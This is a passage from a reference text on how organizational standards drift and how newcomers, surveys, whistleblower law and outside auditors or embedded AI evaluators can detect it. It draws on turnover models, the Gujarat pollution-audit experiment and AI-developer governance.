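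MacNeil and Sherif give an example from the United States Army. Before the Second World War, enlisted men addressed officers in the third person ("Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?"). Old soldiers taught the custom to the first wartime conscripts, with some success, but after a year of war only a few veterans still used it. The conscripts saw no point in it. A newcomer who arrives after the last accident and has never heard why a safety rule exists may see as little point in the rule.

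### March's model of learning in both directions

In the experiments, the group's norm was just the sum of what its members said. A company also has written policies, training and habits, which shape new staff and which new staff occasionally change. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), the organization theorist James March simulated this exchange. His model world has 30 facts, each either 1 or −1. Each of 50 employees has a belief about every fact, which may be right, wrong or blank. The organization has a "code" of accepted beliefs, which starts blank.

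In each period, wherever an employee's belief differs from the code's, the employee adopts the code's belief with a fixed probability, the socialization rate. Nobody in the model checks the facts directly. The code also changes, but only in response to employees who are right about more facts than it is. If those who disagree with the code on a fact outnumber those who agree by *m* people, the code switches to their view with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*, where *p* measures how responsive the organization is. At *p* = 0.5, a margin of one person changes the code half the time, and a margin of three changes it about 88 percent of the time.

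Employees and the organization's code eventually agree on everything, whether or not it is true, and then stop changing. Their shared beliefs end up most accurate when employees adopt the code slowly and the code responds to employees quickly, because the code can change only in response to people who disagree with it. If nearly everyone conforms right away, the disagreement disappears before the organization can learn from it.

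March then let employees leave at random and replaced them with recruits with random beliefs. Turnover only made the code worse when socialization was slow, but a moderate amount improved it when socialization was fast, even though the average recruit knew less than the person who had left. Recruits occasionally knew something the code lacked, whereas it already contained what long-serving employees knew.

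The effect was larger when the world changed. March gave each fact a 2 percent chance of reversing in every period. Without turnover, the code's accuracy rose for a while and then fell to chance, because everyone agreed and nobody could correct it. When a tenth of the employees were replaced in each period, the code stayed moderately accurate. A drifting organization has much the same problem, although its original standard stays fixed while beliefs move away from it.

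*Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which adds more realistic features to March's simulation, also finds that a low level of turnover helps and offsets some of the harm of rapid socialization. Both results depend on the simulations' assumptions and cannot show that companies work this way. March's assumption that the code responds only to employees who know more than it does is especially generous, because it means the organization always knows whom to believe. When Carmen Segarra and her colleagues at the New York Fed disagreed about Goldman Sachs, the Fed did not know this.

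March also assumes that recruits' beliefs are unrelated to the organizational code, and notes that hiring people who already agree with it would greatly reduce the benefit. An AI developer that recruits mainly from its competitors, or selects for enthusiasm about its mission, gets less benefit from each new hire than one would expect from its hiring figures.

In March's simulation, the employees who conformed slowly contributed most to improving the organizational code, while those who conformed quickly gained most from the improvement. March concludes that individuals have no obvious incentive to learn slowly when everyone around them learns fast.

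### The turnover arithmetic

A simple calculation can show how these quantities are related. It is this reference's own illustration, and nobody has tested it against a real company.

Let *r* be the share of staff who are new each month and *a* the monthly rate at which newcomers adapt. The share of staff who have not yet adapted rises as people join. It falls as newcomers adapt, and also as people leave or the company grows around them. When these flows balance, the share is

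*r* / (*r* + *a*).

Suppose 3 percent of staff are new each month and newcomers take three months to adapt on average, so that *a* is one third. Then about 8 percent of staff still see the company as outsiders do, or 41 people in a company of 500. That number would be about 15 if adaptation took one month and about 132 if it took a year. The three-month figure is a placeholder, since the research on judgment provides no better estimate.

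The share of fresh observers depends only on the ratio of *r* to *a*. Doubling either the hiring rate or the time newcomers take to adapt would raise it from 8 to 15 percent. A company that does not want to hire more people can get the same increase by keeping its newcomers fresh for longer.

A second formula concerns the norm itself. Let *d* be the distance the group's standard drifts each month, in whatever unit one likes, and let *k* be the share of their entry standard that newcomers keep after they have settled in. For now, suppose that they arrive with the group's original standard. If *k* is 1, they never give any of it up, and if *k* is 0, they adopt the group's standard completely. Each month, replacing a share *r* of the staff pulls the average back by *r* times *k* times the distance drifted so far. Drift stops growing when this pull equals *d*, which happens at a distance of

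*d* / (*rk*).

With *d* = 1 and *r* = 3 percent, the group settles 33 units from its original standard if newcomers keep all of theirs, and 333 units away if they keep a tenth. The larger figure matters little in practice, because the group would take about nineteen years to get halfway there. After three years with no turnover, the group has drifted 36 units. With 3 percent turnover, it has drifted 22 units if newcomers keep all of their standard and 34 if they keep a tenth. In the last case, turnover has barely slowed the drift even though the company has replaced most of its staff.

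The adaptation rate *a* does not appear in the second formula, so where the group ends up depends on how completely newcomers adapt, not how fast. Their speed determines how many people could still raise an objection today. Pierce and Snyder's inspectors adapted quickly but took on less than a fifth of the difference between garages, which would make *k* about 0.8. MacNeil and Sherif replaced a quarter of the group in each session. If the newcomers caused all of the change in the norm, the speed at which it faded implies a *k* of about 0.9 for the 18-inch groups and 0.5 for the 12-inch groups.

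These figures are probably too high for the practices that matter most at an AI developer. The inspectors knew the legal test and the boys could see the light, so both could check the group's norm for themselves. Weick and Gilfillan's easy procedures, which no generation had a reason to change, correspond to a *k* close to zero. A new employee who learns both a practice and the standard for judging it from the same colleagues is likely to be closer to that case.

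Newcomers may not arrive with the group's original standard either. If the whole industry has moved and their entry standard is a distance *e* from the original, the group settles at *e* + *d*/(*rk*). Hiring faster does not reduce *e*. The same formula applies to a company that began with stricter rules than its competitors. New staff pull it toward the looser practice they came from, and hiring more of them strengthens that pull.

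### A developer that triples in a year

A company can work out *r* by counting start dates on its payroll. An outsider can estimate the minimum from published headcounts. If staff grow from *H₁* to *H₂* over *n* months, new people make up at least ln(*H₂*/*H₁*)/*n* of the staff each month on average. The true figure is higher because headcounts don't show hires who replaced people who left.

If an AI developer grows from 1,000 to 3,000 people in twelve months, growth alone puts *r* at about 9 percent. If newcomers take three months to adapt, about 650 people, more than a fifth of the staff, have not yet adapted at the end of the year. Drift would settle at 11 units if newcomers kept their entry standard and at 109 if they kept a tenth of it. Both distances are a third of what they would be with *r* at 3 percent. On these numbers, rapid growth appears to protect strongly against drift.

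The figures are less reassuring if newcomers don't know the original rule. At least two-thirds of the 3,000 employees have been there for under a year. Anyone who joined after the executive's exceptions became routine has never seen the two-person rule apply to everybody, and may not know that it once did. The early staff, now less than a third of the company, could tell them. In March's simulation, too, heavy turnover lowers what the organization knows, even where moderate turnover raises it. As a company grows, it gains people who might find the exception strange, but the share who remember the rule shrinks. Giving every new employee the original rule in writing, with the reason for it, could make up for part of that loss.

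Many newcomers will also learn the job from people who are barely less new. It is an open question whether that slows adaptation, because there are fewer settled insiders to copy, or speeds it up, because recent converts are persuasive teachers. MacNeil and Sherif's results lean toward faster adaptation for modest departures, since their 12-inch norm survived for several sessions among boys who had learned it only from one another.

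### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formulas treat a norm as an average of people's opinions, which leaves out much of what a company accepts. Levitt and March (1988) describe organizations as learning by turning experience into routines, including forms, rules, procedures and technologies, and these can survive a great deal of turnover. For example, an executive's exception may exist as a setting in the access software, which would still let the same accounts through after everyone who approved it had left.

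The arithmetic also leaves out resets, in which one person's objection makes the whole group reconsider. Because it moves the group only by small amounts as individuals come and go, it understates what a single determined newcomer can do in a company where people listen. If most of the 41 unadapted people in the company of 500 stay silent, it overstates their influence.

The model also assumes the drift *d* is constant, but a leader who controls when exceptions are granted can hold back after a burst of hiring and resume once the new people have settled in. Someone watching for this would look at when exceptions were granted as well as how many.

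The most serious omission is variation between teams, because *r* is an average over the company. A covert power grab needs the cooperation of only a few people, and the leader probably chooses them. Suppose the 3,000-person developer has a team of eight around the executive that has admitted nobody for two years, so its *r* is zero. For that team, the first formula gives no unadapted members and the second gives drift without limit, even though the company as a whole reports that a fifth of its staff are new. Anyone who uses turnover as a safeguard should calculate it separately for the teams that control the most capable models, and ask who chooses their new members.

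## Collecting what newcomers see and measuring the gap

Newcomers who notice something odd often don't mention it unless asked. A company can learn more by asking every newcomer the same questions at fixed times, and the answers also help it estimate how far its standards have drifted.

### Why noticing seldom becomes a report

Boykis's *Both pyramids are white* describes a 1971 Soviet film in which a researcher shows a group of children a white pyramid and a black one, and tells them to call both white whenever a new child joins. The new children can see that one is black but call both white anyway, and one girl explains that everyone else had said so. Adults in the film do the same. The film is a demonstration, and its makers could have left out anyone who resisted. Still, the newcomers it shows changed only what they were willing to say.

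Reporting wrongdoing at work is riskier than naming a color. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, combined results from 26 samples with 18,781 people. In a passage quoted in *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media*, they reason that older, senior employees with long service are more likely to speak up than to leave, because they have the commitment and the power to do so. The passage offers an explanation but doesn't give the size of the difference. If they are right, long service gives people the standing to object to a practice while also getting them used to it.

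Even a newcomer who speaks up may change nothing. Kane and Rink (2016), in *When and how groups utilize dissenting newcomer knowledge*, cite a review of fifty years of research that found groups seldom use what newcomers know. Work by Kane, Argote and Levine, among others, suggests that groups often pass over a newcomer's better method because of how they regard the newcomer. Groups listen more when they have been performing badly or when the newcomer's method is clearly better.

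In 2004, Choi and Levine tested newcomers' influence on three-person teams that monitored planes in a simulated airspace. Some teams chose their own strategy, and the others were assigned one. After a work shift, the experimenters told each team that it had succeeded or failed and replaced one member with a confederate, who proposed a new strategy. The confederate had more influence on teams that had been assigned their strategy and on teams told they had failed. Groups usually adopt a normalized practice by their own decisions and keep it because nothing bad follows, so a newcomer is likely to have the least influence where drift has gone furthest.

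A group can close itself to newcomers very quickly. Silicon Canals, a news site, describes a June 2026 study by Phlegar and colleagues in which two strangers chatted online for five minutes before a third person joined them. Each team then chose one of four applicants for a job as a pilot. Everyone received notes that made the best applicant look like the worst, and one team member also had information that corrected this. When that member was one of the original pair, 28.7 percent of the 370 teams chose correctly. When it was the newcomer, 15 percent did, which is below the 25 percent expected from picking at random. The researchers had not registered their predictions in advance, and the study involved only ten minutes of typing, so the result may not hold in a workplace.

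Hayashi (2023), in *Newcomers and the Innovative Group Process*, found the opposite. In experiments with psychology students that used conversational computer programs, a new perspective changed the majority's view more when it came from a newcomer than from an original member. So newcomers are not always at a disadvantage, but a company would be unwise to assume that the groups that most need correcting will be receptive to them.

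### How a newcomer words an objection

Kane and Rink tested whether a newcomer's wording matters. They had 61 three-person groups fold paper boats on a small production line. After three rounds, a trained confederate replaced one member and proposed a routine that needed fewer folds. In some groups she said "we should use this better routine", and in others "you should". The experimenters also told some groups that she was joining permanently and others that she was joining temporarily.

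Overall, 54 percent of the groups adopted her routine. When she was joining permanently, 69 percent adopted it if she said "we" and 31 percent if she said "you". When she was there temporarily, the figures were 67 and 50 percent. Kane and Rink conclude that a group wants to know whether a permanent newcomer will fit in before it uses her ideas, but doesn't much care whether a temporary one will.

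The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weak. Each condition had only 14 to 16 groups, and the true value of the temporary newcomer's 17-point difference could easily be zero or as large as the permanent newcomer's. Combining the two wordings, groups took up the routine 59 percent of the time from temporary newcomers and 50 percent of the time from permanent ones, a difference of about three groups. The evidence for the wording result is stronger. This is a problem for anyone collecting objections, because people seldom say "we" about a group they have just joined. A new engineer would naturally write "you let the executive's team skip the log", which is less persuasive than the same objection with "we".

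The boats were also an easy case, because anyone could count the folds and see that the new routine was shorter. Someone who objects to a standing exception has no such proof, and colleagues who accept the objection have to admit that something they have been doing is wrong.

### Trainee doctors as observers

British hospitals get a steady supply of newcomers because doctors in training move regularly from one hospital to another. A contributor to a blog of the medical journal The BMJ wrote that senior staff can stop acknowledging problems that have become the norm around them. The contributor added that junior doctors often know about the problems but lack "the knowledge, courage, or system" to do anything.

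Robert Francis, the lawyer who led the public inquiry into poor care at Stafford Hospital, reached a similar view in 2013. In a passage quoted in Huwae's *Valuable Eyes and Ears*, he called trainees invaluable eyes and ears who "come without preconceptions". He said that hospitals should make full use of every way of hearing their concerns. Lord Ribeiro told the House of Lords that Francis had also recommended that the General Medical Council require routine visits to hospitals that train doctors (Parallel Parliament, *NHS: Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Debate*, 2013).

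The same year, Sir Bruce Keogh, the National Health Service's medical director, reviewed 14 hospital trusts with higher death rates than expected. According to the NHS's *Keogh review final report*, his staff first analyzed data to decide what to ask. Teams of 15 to 20 people then visited each trust, sometimes without warning. The teams included junior doctors and student nurses as well as patients, senior doctors and managers, and they held focus groups with each trust's trainees. A junior doctor on one team, quoted by the Faculty of Medical Leadership and Management in *FMLM backs the findings of the Keogh Review*, said that many of the key findings came from trainees in those groups. The teams found problems that some trusts' boards had not known about, and the government put 11 of the 14 trusts into special measures.

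The trainees had presumably seen much of this before the teams arrived, but this time someone from outside the hospital asked them. The review is not evidence of how reliable trainees are, because Keogh's teams went only to trusts already under suspicion, and nobody knows how often trainees at good hospitals would have told a focus group that something was badly wrong.

A hospital can survey its own trainees without a national review. Huwae describes such a survey at Milton Keynes Hospital and lists the changes that followed, including £1.5 million for staffing, 100 new nurses, a formal handover between medical shifts and two more blood-testing machines. The hospital may have planned some of these changes anyway, but the list pairs complaints with responses, so trainees could see what came of their complaints.

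Many trainee doctors fear for their careers if they speak up, but the General Medical Council surveys them nationally, so they can raise a concern with a body that does not run the hospital. New staff at an AI developer lack this advantage, and the nearest equivalent for AI staff is the law.

### What California law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. Under the state's Labor Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, an AI developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting a concern to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must reasonably believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act's transparency rules.

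Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the person who made each report monthly updates on what the company has done. They must share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, but they don't have to share a report with an officer or director it accuses. Someone setting up a check on leaders could copy that exception.

The protection has gaps that matter for newcomers:

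- Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, suggests that this includes most staff whose work relates to safety, but courts may have to settle it. Contractors have no protection.
- A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a leader secretly directed a model to carry out an attack, it would fall outside this part of the definition, however large the damage.
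- An employee may use the anonymous channel in good faith, but can sue for retaliation only if she had reasonable cause for her belief. A newcomer who is merely surprised by something may not meet that test.
- A developer can tell staff about these rights once a year. A new hire could therefore learn of them months after she was best able to notice anything.

The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, although an employee who sues can also win damages.

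San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that early drafts of SB 53 covered contractors, board members and all employees, until amendments in early September 2025 removed most of them. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version as a way to protect trade secrets and to keep people from using the protections unfairly against companies. The article says the law protects staff only if a safety problem has already hurt someone or they predict a disaster. LawAI reads the law more generously, as letting any employee report violations of SB 53 to the government, including a large developer's failure to follow the safety framework it must publish. The statute's text supports LawAI's reading because it leaves California's general whistleblower law in force.

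So where a company writes its rules has a legal effect. An employee who sees the executive's team ignoring the two-person approval rule from the earlier example can probably report a violation of state law if the rule appears in the published framework, but probably not if it exists only on an internal page.

### A log of surprises

Most of what newcomers notice will be far too small or uncertain for a legal report, so they need an ordinary way to raise it. As of October 2026, no large AI developer appears to have published a program for collecting these observations from new staff. Nobody has tested the design below as a whole, but the evidence supports several of its parts.

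Before her first day, and before anyone gives her the company's handbook, the newcomer writes down how she expects the company to work. She answers a fixed set of questions, such as these:

1. Who may use an internal model without logging it?
2. Who may waive a safety rule, and who finds out when they do?
3. Who can change a model's instructions or training data without a second person checking?
4. Who can give someone access to the most capable model, and who can take it away?
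5. Which projects would you expect to be unable to ask about?
6. If your manager's manager broke a safety rule, whom would you tell?

She answers the same questions again after 30 and 90 days, this time describing what she has found, and adds anything else that surprised her. Since newcomers may adapt within weeks, she should keep notes from the first day. Her answers from before she arrived are the most valuable, because nobody at the company had influenced them.

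Comparing her three sets of answers shows how she has changed. Suppose she lists the executive's standing exception as a surprise on day 30 and leaves it out on day 90. She may have learned a good reason for it, or she may have stopped noticing it. The day-90 form should include her earlier entry and a question about what has changed since. Answers from enough newcomers would also show how quickly their judgment changes, which the research on inspectors and new employees does not.

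Fixed questions matter because newcomers tend to take up the changes an organization is already discussing. In *Adjusting to the Emergent*, Revsbæk (2014) interviewed new staff, their colleagues and their managers at a Danish manufacturer and found that newcomers oriented themselves toward the change the company wanted. That helps a manager who wants new ideas, but a company that asks only for suggestions may hear little about practices that nobody in charge wants to change.

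Someone outside the newcomer's reporting line should read the entries, so that the person who decides her pay does not see them first. This reader can also restate a complaint as a question. If the engineer writes that "you" let the executive's team skip the log, the reader can ask the security team, "Which accounts does the log leave out, and who approved that?" This removes the wording that Kane and Rink found to work against newcomers, and it helps to hide who raised the point. Hiding her identity is harder in a small group, because if a team of eight has taken on one person this year, everyone will know who asked. The reader could put the same question to several teams at once, though that would take more time.

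Every entry should get a written reply by a fixed date. Boykis relays a programmer's account of what usually happens instead. A newcomer is appalled by something, and the old hands say they know about it and are concerned. The newcomer gets used to it and later gives the next appalled newcomer the same answer. A useful reply contains something a reader can check: the rule that allows the practice, the name of the person who approved an exception and the date it ends, or an admission that nobody approved it. Whoever benefits from the exception should not write the reply.

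The work is manageable. A developer that grows from 1,000 to 3,000 people in a year hires at least 2,000. If each makes three entries, the reader gets about 115 a week and, at 15 minutes each, spends about 29 hours on them. Many will concern broken software or confusing instructions, which are worth fixing anyway. Answering them also gives newcomers reason to expect an answer to a more serious entry.

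### Why the standard needs a date

The log compares the company with what newcomers expect, so it fails if their expectations have moved too. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named this problem shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation of fisheries scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured losses from there. If a stock shrinks by 30 percent in each of three generations, each generation will report a 30 percent loss, although 66 percent of the fish will be gone by the end.

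In the O-ring case, the same people came to accept more and more damage. In Pauly's case, each scientist can apply the same standard for a whole career. The baseline still moves because turnover, which should bring in fresh eyes, also removes the people who remember the earlier stocks.

A change at Anthropic shows how this could happen at an AI developer. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect on February 24, 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month, in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would be less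 able to do safety research. The argument against the change is that it removes the required pause when a rival is close, which is when competition and the temptation to cut corners are strongest.

Anthropic changed its policy openly, so it did not drift without noticing. But someone who joined in March 2026 has never worked there under the old pledge. If she were asked in a survey whether a developer may go on training a model without adequate safeguards because a rival is close, she might reasonably say yes, since the policy she was given when she joined allows it. A colleague who joined in 2023 might just as reasonably say no. An outsider can tell that the company's rule has changed, and in which direction, only because dated copies of both versions exist.

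A company should therefore keep every version of its safety rules, with the date, the reason for the rule, the person who approved it and the text it replaced. New staff should first write down their expectations, then receive the earlier versions along with the current one. An outside body should hold copies so that nobody inside the company can change the record. People can keep a rule's wording while changing its meaning, as NASA did with its safety factor, so each rule also needs a few worked examples of what it forbids.

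### The same scenarios for three groups

The company can turn those examples into a test by writing them as short scenarios that leave out the outcome, since knowing the outcome changes people's judgment. One might read: "A team needs a model without safeguards to meet a deadline. The rule requires two approvals. The second approver is traveling, so the team leader goes ahead and gets the signature the next day." New staff, long-serving staff and outsiders each say whether the conduct in each scenario is acceptable and what else they would want to know. A few scenarios should describe conduct that is clearly allowed or clearly forbidden, to check that people are reading carefully.

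The pattern of answers suggests where to look, though each pattern has more than one explanation.

| Who objects | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Newcomers and outsiders, but not long-serving staff | The company has drifted, or long-serving staff know a good reason for the practice |
| Outsiders only | Newcomers have already adapted, the whole industry accepts the practice, or outsiders have misunderstood it |
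| Long-serving staff only | The company used to be stricter than the places its recruits come from |
| Nobody, although the written rule forbids it | Everyone's standard has moved, or the rule was never sensible |

The people who write a rule should also judge the scenarios on the day it takes effect. Their answers give the company a baseline to compare later staff against, which newcomers, outside reviewers and rotated staff can't provide.

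The outsiders should not all come from other technology companies. Boykis quotes an essay about a software project whose members thought it was doing better than average. The essay's author had worked out that it was among the worst of its kind at keeping its code working, and he wrote that nearly any project could do much better with little effort. The most common response from other programmers was that everybody breaks their code a few times a week. A panel of those programmers would have told the project's members that their record was normal.

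It also helps to ask people what they think most of their colleagues would say. If 60 percent of staff privately call a practice unacceptable but expect only 20 percent of their colleagues to agree, their standards have moved less than the company's conduct has, and many are going along with what they wrongly believe is the majority view. Publishing the result might be enough to start a discussion, because those who object would learn that they are in the majority.

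The survey should ask what people think of a practice, not whether they would report it. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found that the characteristics they studied were more closely related to intending to report wrongdoing than to actually reporting it. Researchers often worry that answers about hypothetical cases do not predict whistleblowing, although Oelrich (2021) points out in *Intention without action* that this concern has had little evidence behind it. Either way, if 90 percent of staff said they would report a power grab, that would be poor evidence that any of them would.

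A developer with a few hundred staff will see only large differences on any one scenario, because the groups it compares are small. If 18 of 30 newcomers and 18 of 60 long-serving staff object to a scenario, the gap is 30 percentage points, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 51. The results could also show a leader who wanted to loosen a rule in steps which steps staff would accept, so the answers to individual scenarios should go first to someone who does not report to that leader.

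### Estimating what nobody listed

Surveys cover only practices that someone thought to ask about. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations, gives a rough idea of how many problems nobody has listed. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, an ecologist catches some, marks them and puts them back. If half the fish in a second catch are marked, the first catch was probably about half the fish in the lake.

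Suppose that newcomers' logs contain 20 separate problems and outside reviewers, working without seeing the logs, list 15. Ten problems appear on both lists. The newcomers found ten of the reviewers' 15, or two-thirds, so their own 20 are probably about two-thirds of the total. That gives

20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

The two lists together contain 25 different problems, so about five remain that nobody has found. Because the numbers are small, this estimate is imprecise, and a standard margin of error runs from zero to about eleven hidden problems.

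The method assumes that finding a problem on one list makes it no more likely to appear on the other. This is rarely true at a company, because some problems are easier to notice than others. Suppose there are 40 problems, of which 12 are so obvious that both groups find them. Each group also finds seven of the other 28, with about two of these in common. Both lists then have 19 entries, and 14 match. The formula gives about 26 problems in all, and the two lists together contain 24. The company would conclude that two problems were missing from the lists, when 16 were. If both groups share a blind spot, the true number is higher than the estimate, sometimes much higher.

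Missed matches have the opposite effect. If newcomers and reviewers describe the same problem in different words, and the person comparing the lists recognizes only eight of the ten matches, the estimate rises from 30 to between 37 and 38. Two people should match the lists separately and settle their disagreements before anyone calculates the estimate.

Few matches should therefore worry a company more than many matches should reassure it. Both newcomers and reviewers are likely to miss a covert practice at the top, since neither group may get near the people involved. One remedy is to draw up a second list from a different kind of evidence. The executive's team can avoid the access log, but a large model uses a lot of computing power, which someone has to pay for. Hours of computing that match no logged use would belong on that list, though an executive who also controls the bills could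 hide them.

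## Choosing outside reviewers: selection, payment and the right to publish

An outside reviewer examines an organization's practices without working for it, but the organization usually chooses the reviewer, pays the fee and can pick someone else next time. Measuring how much this distorts reviews requires someone to check the same facts independently, which rarely happens. One exception was a large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where four economists worked with the pollution regulator to change the arrangement for about half of the factories.

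### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney smoke, and sends a report to the regulator. The rules let the state strike off auditors who filed false reports, and barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. Yet auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Proper sampling at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

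Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half at random and changed four things for the audits of 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
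3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat visits were called back-checks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors, judged by the back-checks, earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges took readings at a sample of those plants too. The plants' own auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants were within the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the colleges found 59 percent over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

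The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at their assigned plants, so the improvement did not depend on finding better auditors. The auditors had a conflict of interest, but their baseline had not drifted, since they knew the legal limit well enough to report readings just below it.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. On average, plants with assigned auditors polluted less by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

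The improvement was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power over 70 percent of the time. For readings below 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10 percent of the time. Honest reports seem to have changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

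The plants received all four changes together, so the researchers cannot say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another, because without back-checks an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings, and if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract customers. Reported pollution at the assigned plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence for the bonus. The three-year limit on audit firms already applied before the experiment, so that kind of rotation had not kept the auditors honest.

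### Better behavior during a visit

Even an honest reviewer may see an organization at its best. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects them without warning every 18 to 36 months and can withdraw accreditation. *Under Scrutiny*, an article by Miller from Harvard Medical School, describes a 2017 study in which Michael Barnett and colleagues used these visits as a natural experiment. They examined 2008 to 2012 records from 1,984 hospitals for older and disabled patients covered by the federal Medicare program, comparing those admitted during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before or after.

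Of the patients admitted during inspections, 7.03 percent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent of the others. After adjustment the difference was 0.12 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.01 to 0.22. About 245,000 patients were admitted during inspection weeks, so the adjusted figure implies roughly 290 fewer deaths among them, though the true number could be anywhere from 25 to 540. At major teaching hospitals, the death rate fell from 6.41 to 5.93 percent during inspections. Because the hospitals did not choose the inspection dates, hidden differences between patients are less likely to distort this comparison than they were in the studies of anesthesia handovers.

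The difference disappeared soon after the inspectors left. Barnett and colleagues also found no change in infections caught in the hospital or in most of the other safety measures they examined. They suspect that staff paid closer attention while someone was watching, but they could not tell from their records what staff did differently. The Joint Commission told Becker's, a hospital trade publication, that hospitals should work out what they do differently in inspection weeks and do it all year.

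*Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* measured the same effect more directly, using open and hidden observers trained in the same way. Hand-washing compliance was 24 percentage points higher when the observer was visible.

At the AI developer in the earlier example, the executive's team might follow the two-person approval rule while evaluators are on site and go back to the exception a week later. Evaluators therefore need records from before the company knew they were coming, and someone who will check again after they leave.

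A visitor may see a normalized practice more easily than one that staff know is wrong. People hide or suspend what they expect a visitor to object to. They have no reason to do so with a practice that nobody in the group finds objectionable, so a visitor with a different standard can observe it. This is an inference from the hospital results, which do not test it. Staff would find it harder to keep up good behavior during a longer visit, but the reviewer would also have more time to absorb the group's standard.

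### Five conditions for embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside reviewer who works inside an AI developer for weeks or months with access to internal systems and staff. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to host such evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. Few groups can do the work. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), most are small nonprofits, such as Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), and nobody had settled how to fund them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) adds that they have no uniform rules and much less power than the companies they assess.

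On September 18 a group of evaluation organizations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories set five conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No AI developer owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or makes their pay depend on what they find.
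2. Developers bring in several organizations with different expertise, and let them publish where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. Developers may request redactions only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety.
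4. Developers do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators can be confident that their funding will continue.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who assess similar risks, including private conversations with staff.

The first condition addresses one of the problems in Gujarat, payment that depends on the result. The fourth would protect evaluators from losing their income if someone set up a way of paying them that the developer could not stop. But the signatories do not ask for anyone other than the developer to choose the evaluator, or for back-checks. Two organizations examining the same company could act as a partial back-check if they looked at some of the same things.

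A writer in the online magazine Tech Policy Press proposes something closer to Gujarat's central fund. AI developers would pool money to pay for assessments, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would start the fund. If the developers also chose who received the money, they could still favor agreeable evaluators, so an outside board would have to make the grants.

Assigning evaluators to AI developers at random would be harder than assigning auditors was in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year, because there are few AI evaluators and each would need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for fields like this.

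Back-checks are also easier for chimney smoke than for AI models, because two people who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar numbers. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings tested. However, some aspects of a developer's conduct can be checked. A second evaluator could pick one in five uses of the model without safeguards, at random and without notice, and check each for the two approvals.

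### Former employees, shared donors and future access

Some of the objections that the Forum's members raise against developers could also be raised against them. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the funding and staff of the Forum's twelve member organizations. It describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities, many of them connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of one evaluation group, for example, had been OpenAI's policy and ethics advisor and had run AI programs at a charity.

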